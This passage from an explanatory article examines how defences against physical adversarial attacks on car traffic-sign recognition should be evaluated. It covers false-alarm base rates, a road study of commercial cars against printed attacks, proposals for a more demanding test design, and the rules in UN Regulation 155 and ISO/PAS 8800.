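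Successive frames show the same sign under the same lamp, so their errors are not independent. In the extreme case, the detector flags every frame of 1.5% of clean signs and no frames of the rest. The false-alarm rate per frame is still 1.5%, but the stricter rule prevents no false alarms, because the detector flags those signs in all ten frames.

In a less extreme and more plausible case, 2% of signs would stand near a flickering lamp that triggers the detector in 60% of frames, and the other 98% would trigger it in about 0.3%. The average is again 1.5% per frame. Nearly every sign near a lamp would pass the threshold of 5 in 10 at some point, so about 2% of all clean signs would cause an alarm, over 1,000 times the figure for independent errors.

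An alarm rate per frame doesn't show whether the alarms came from one sign on one drive or from many. A thousand frames from one approach to one sign provide little evidence of what will happen at the next sign. Researchers therefore need to report how many separate signs and drives caused an alarm, and under which lamps.

### How many alarms would be genuine?

The answer also depends on how often anyone attacks a sign. If q is the share of sign passings with an attack, then

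share of alarms that are genuine = (q × true positive rate) / (q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate)

Both rates here apply to a whole sign, not a single frame. The true value of q is unknown, so the table uses two assumed values, one attack in a million passings and one in 10,000. It also assumes that the alarm catches every attack.

| Alarm rule | False alarms per clean sign | Genuine, at 1 attack in a million | Genuine, at 1 attack in 10,000 |
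|---|---|---|---|
| One flag in 90 frames, independent errors | 74% | 1 in 740,000 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 5 flags in 10 frames, independent errors | Below 0.0015% | At least 6% | At least 87% |
| 5 flags in 10 frames, with the lamps in the example | 2% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |

Even if the first and last rules detected every attack, most of their alarms would be false. When one sign in a million is attacked, at least half of the alarms will be genuine only if the detector flags no more than about one clean sign in a million.

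To show with 95% confidence that a detector gives false alarms on fewer than one in a million signs that aren't under attack, a test would need about three million such signs without a false alarm. If each car passes 100 signs a day, a manufacturer could do this in a month by running the detector silently in the background on 1,000 cars, but the test isn't feasible for a university team with one camera.

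If most alarms are false, the consequences depend on how the system responds to them. A car could tolerate thousands of unnecessary restorations by GhostBuster because they do little harm. But a driver who received 20,000 false warnings for every real one would soon ignore them or switch the system off.

### Four commercial cars on a car-park roof

Laboratory results can also overstate the danger. The best evidence comes from a study of commercial cars, which Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four of five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which four, to protect the manufacturers. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limit signs, and one could read both.

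The team used three printed attacks that aim to hide a sign: the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. The manufacturers keep their software secret, so the team designed each attack on two publicly available models and hoped it would also work on the cars. With five pairings of car and sign, this made 30 combinations, and the team did three drives with each.

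The cars started about 50 metres from the sign, farther away than they normally detected it. A drive counted as a successful attack if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. For a speed limit, that was when the car was halfway past the sign, because the cars did not show a new limit any earlier.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | Frames in which it hid a stop sign from a known model | Estimated share of whole approaches |
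|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Overall, 6.67% of the combinations worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The published success rates also did not predict which attack would do best. FTE, which had the highest published rate and had fooled one unnamed commercial car, failed against all four cars tested here. The stickers had the lowest published rate, but one version hid a stop sign from one car in all three runs.

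*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial system in real driving. The newer study shows that such successes are possible but don't generalise well, so a result from one car is weak evidence about others.

### What the cars remembered

Wang and colleagues suspected that memory explained part of the gap, since three of the four cars store a sign until they have passed it, whereas ordinary tracking software typically discards an object within three seconds.

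The last two columns of the table show how much harder it is to hide a sign from a car that stores the signs it detects, because the car can detect and store the sign during any stretch where the attack is weak. SIB hid the sign in more than half of the frames at every distance, and its estimated success rate is still 45.1%. The stickers worked in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and FTE in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres.

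Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks, and the only car fooled by any attack did remember them. Differences between the cars' models probably also matter, but the manufacturers keep them secret, so this can't be checked directly.

The results are also uncertain because each car was tested in only three runs. An attack that worked on half of all drives would still fail in all three runs one time out of eight. Wang and colleagues explain that three runs with 14 signs already took more than two hours per car, and that over 30 runs the daylight would have changed too much for a fair comparison. Their estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of American cars with sign recognition is optimistic, because it counts all sales of the five possible brands, as if one model could represent its whole brand.

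All the attacks tested were printed, and none used invisible light. The team worked on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, and sunlight that bright would overwhelm most of the infrared attacks and weaken the effect of a flickering lamp. The low success rates therefore don't show how the same cars would respond to a lamp at night. There is much less evidence on that, and the infrared tests that Wang published in 2021 covered only one production model.

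A car's memory of the signs it has detected also affects how much a defence helps. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hidden signs has to succeed in only one stretch of the approach, while a defence against false signs has to succeed in all of them. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of working in each of five independent stretches, and a defence reduces this to 60%. The chance of hiding a real sign throughout the approach then falls from 59% to 8%, but the chance of making a false sign appear at least once is still about 99%.

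GhostStripe and most of the infrared attacks on signs try to make a car misread one sign as another, which the commercial study did not test. If the car keeps its first reading, the sign it stores depends on the farthest part of the approach. If later readings replace earlier ones, the stored speed limit depends on the nearest part, while a driver approaching a stop sign might see the car's reading alternate between the right and wrong signs. GhostBuster's per-frame results can't be converted into a rate of wrong decisions without knowing which rule a car follows.

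### A more demanding test

A convincing test would count whole drives and vary the conditions that are known to change the results.

| What to vary | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | At least three, with different shutters and infrared filters | An attack designed for one camera often fails on another |
| Exposure | 1/2000 to 1/250 of a second, and automatic | GhostStripe's chosen error disappeared at 1/250 |
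| Surrounding light | Night, dusk, cloud and sun | Light attacks are strongest in the dark, when street lamps also matter most |
| Speed | Stationary, 10, 30 and 50 km/h | The shape counter of Zimmer and colleagues caught 98% of attacks when stationary but 75% when moving |
| Ordinary lamps | Mains lighting, dimmed LEDs and infrared lamps | They cause correlated false alarms |

The distances and angles used in a test also matter. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches from 3, 6 and 9 metres, but a car at 50 km/h covers 9 metres in two thirds of a second. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, with average precision 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Car cameras capture most signs from roughly that direction, so an average over all angles would overstate how well a defence works on the road.

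If the camera has three settings and each of the other factors in the first four rows of the table has four, there are 192 combinations. Testing each combination with 30 drives would take 5,760 drives, or 288 hours for a single attack at the commercial study's pace of about 20 drives an hour. Even then, 30 drives without a failure in one combination would show only that its true failure rate is probably below 10%.

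Simulation can reduce the amount of road testing needed. *AdvScene* (2026) criticises tests that rely on a limited set of photographs or design a new attack for every view. It rebuilds a real scene on a computer and tests one fixed patch as the viewing conditions change. A similar simulation for light attacks would also have to reproduce the camera's shutter and exposure. It could identify the conditions in which a defence is weakest, so that researchers could concentrate their test drives on them. But the final detection rate should not come from simulation, because GhostBuster's neural network did much worse on real attacks than on simulated ones.

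Someone other than the defence's designers should choose some of the test attacks and keep them secret until the defence is finished. At least one should use a kind of light the designers did not consider. A separate team should then receive the full defence and enough time to design adaptive attacks. Evaluators should report the results for unaware and adaptive attackers side by side, using the same signs and cameras for both.

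Tramèr and colleagues' work also suggests a way to check the attacks used to test defences. One defence appeared to survive changes of up to half the full brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. No model can recognise what was in a picture that is now blank, so the attack must have missed changes that would have worked. A similar check for a road sign would increase the lamp's power until its light drowns out the symbol. If the attack's recorded success rate does not rise, something is wrong with the test.

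Test drives without an attack should include unexpected events. Gupta and Passerone list sudden events that a vehicle's vision system has to handle, such as an approaching emergency vehicle or an unplanned construction zone, and propose standard datasets and measures for future tests. A temporary sign at roadworks is a good test case because it doesn't match the map and often stands near flashing lamps.

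Researchers should also record what the car does, such as missed stops, its speed as it passes the sign, unnecessary braking and how often it hands control to the driver. Guo and colleagues recommend simulation as the safest way to study these effects, but publicly available driving software would first need to be able to read signs. On a closed track, researchers could test production cars directly, as the commercial study did with the cars' displays.

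### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, governs vehicle cybersecurity in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. Before selling a new type of vehicle, a manufacturer must assess the risks, take measures against them and test whether those measures work. The vehicle must also support attack detection and forensic analysis of attempted attacks. This is a good reason to store the original camera frames and their exposure times, so that attacks with light can be investigated.

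The regulation was written mainly with networks, software and electronic components in mind. An attacker who places a lamp beside a road sign doesn't break into any of these, so a manufacturer might treat the attack as either a cybersecurity risk or a limitation of the camera.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, covers the second possibility. It addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles, including errors caused by a model performing poorly in some conditions. Under the specification, developers should set safety requirements for the AI system, justify their training data and tests, and monitor the system in use. Neither document sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate for attacks with light, so each manufacturer must choose and justify its own limits.
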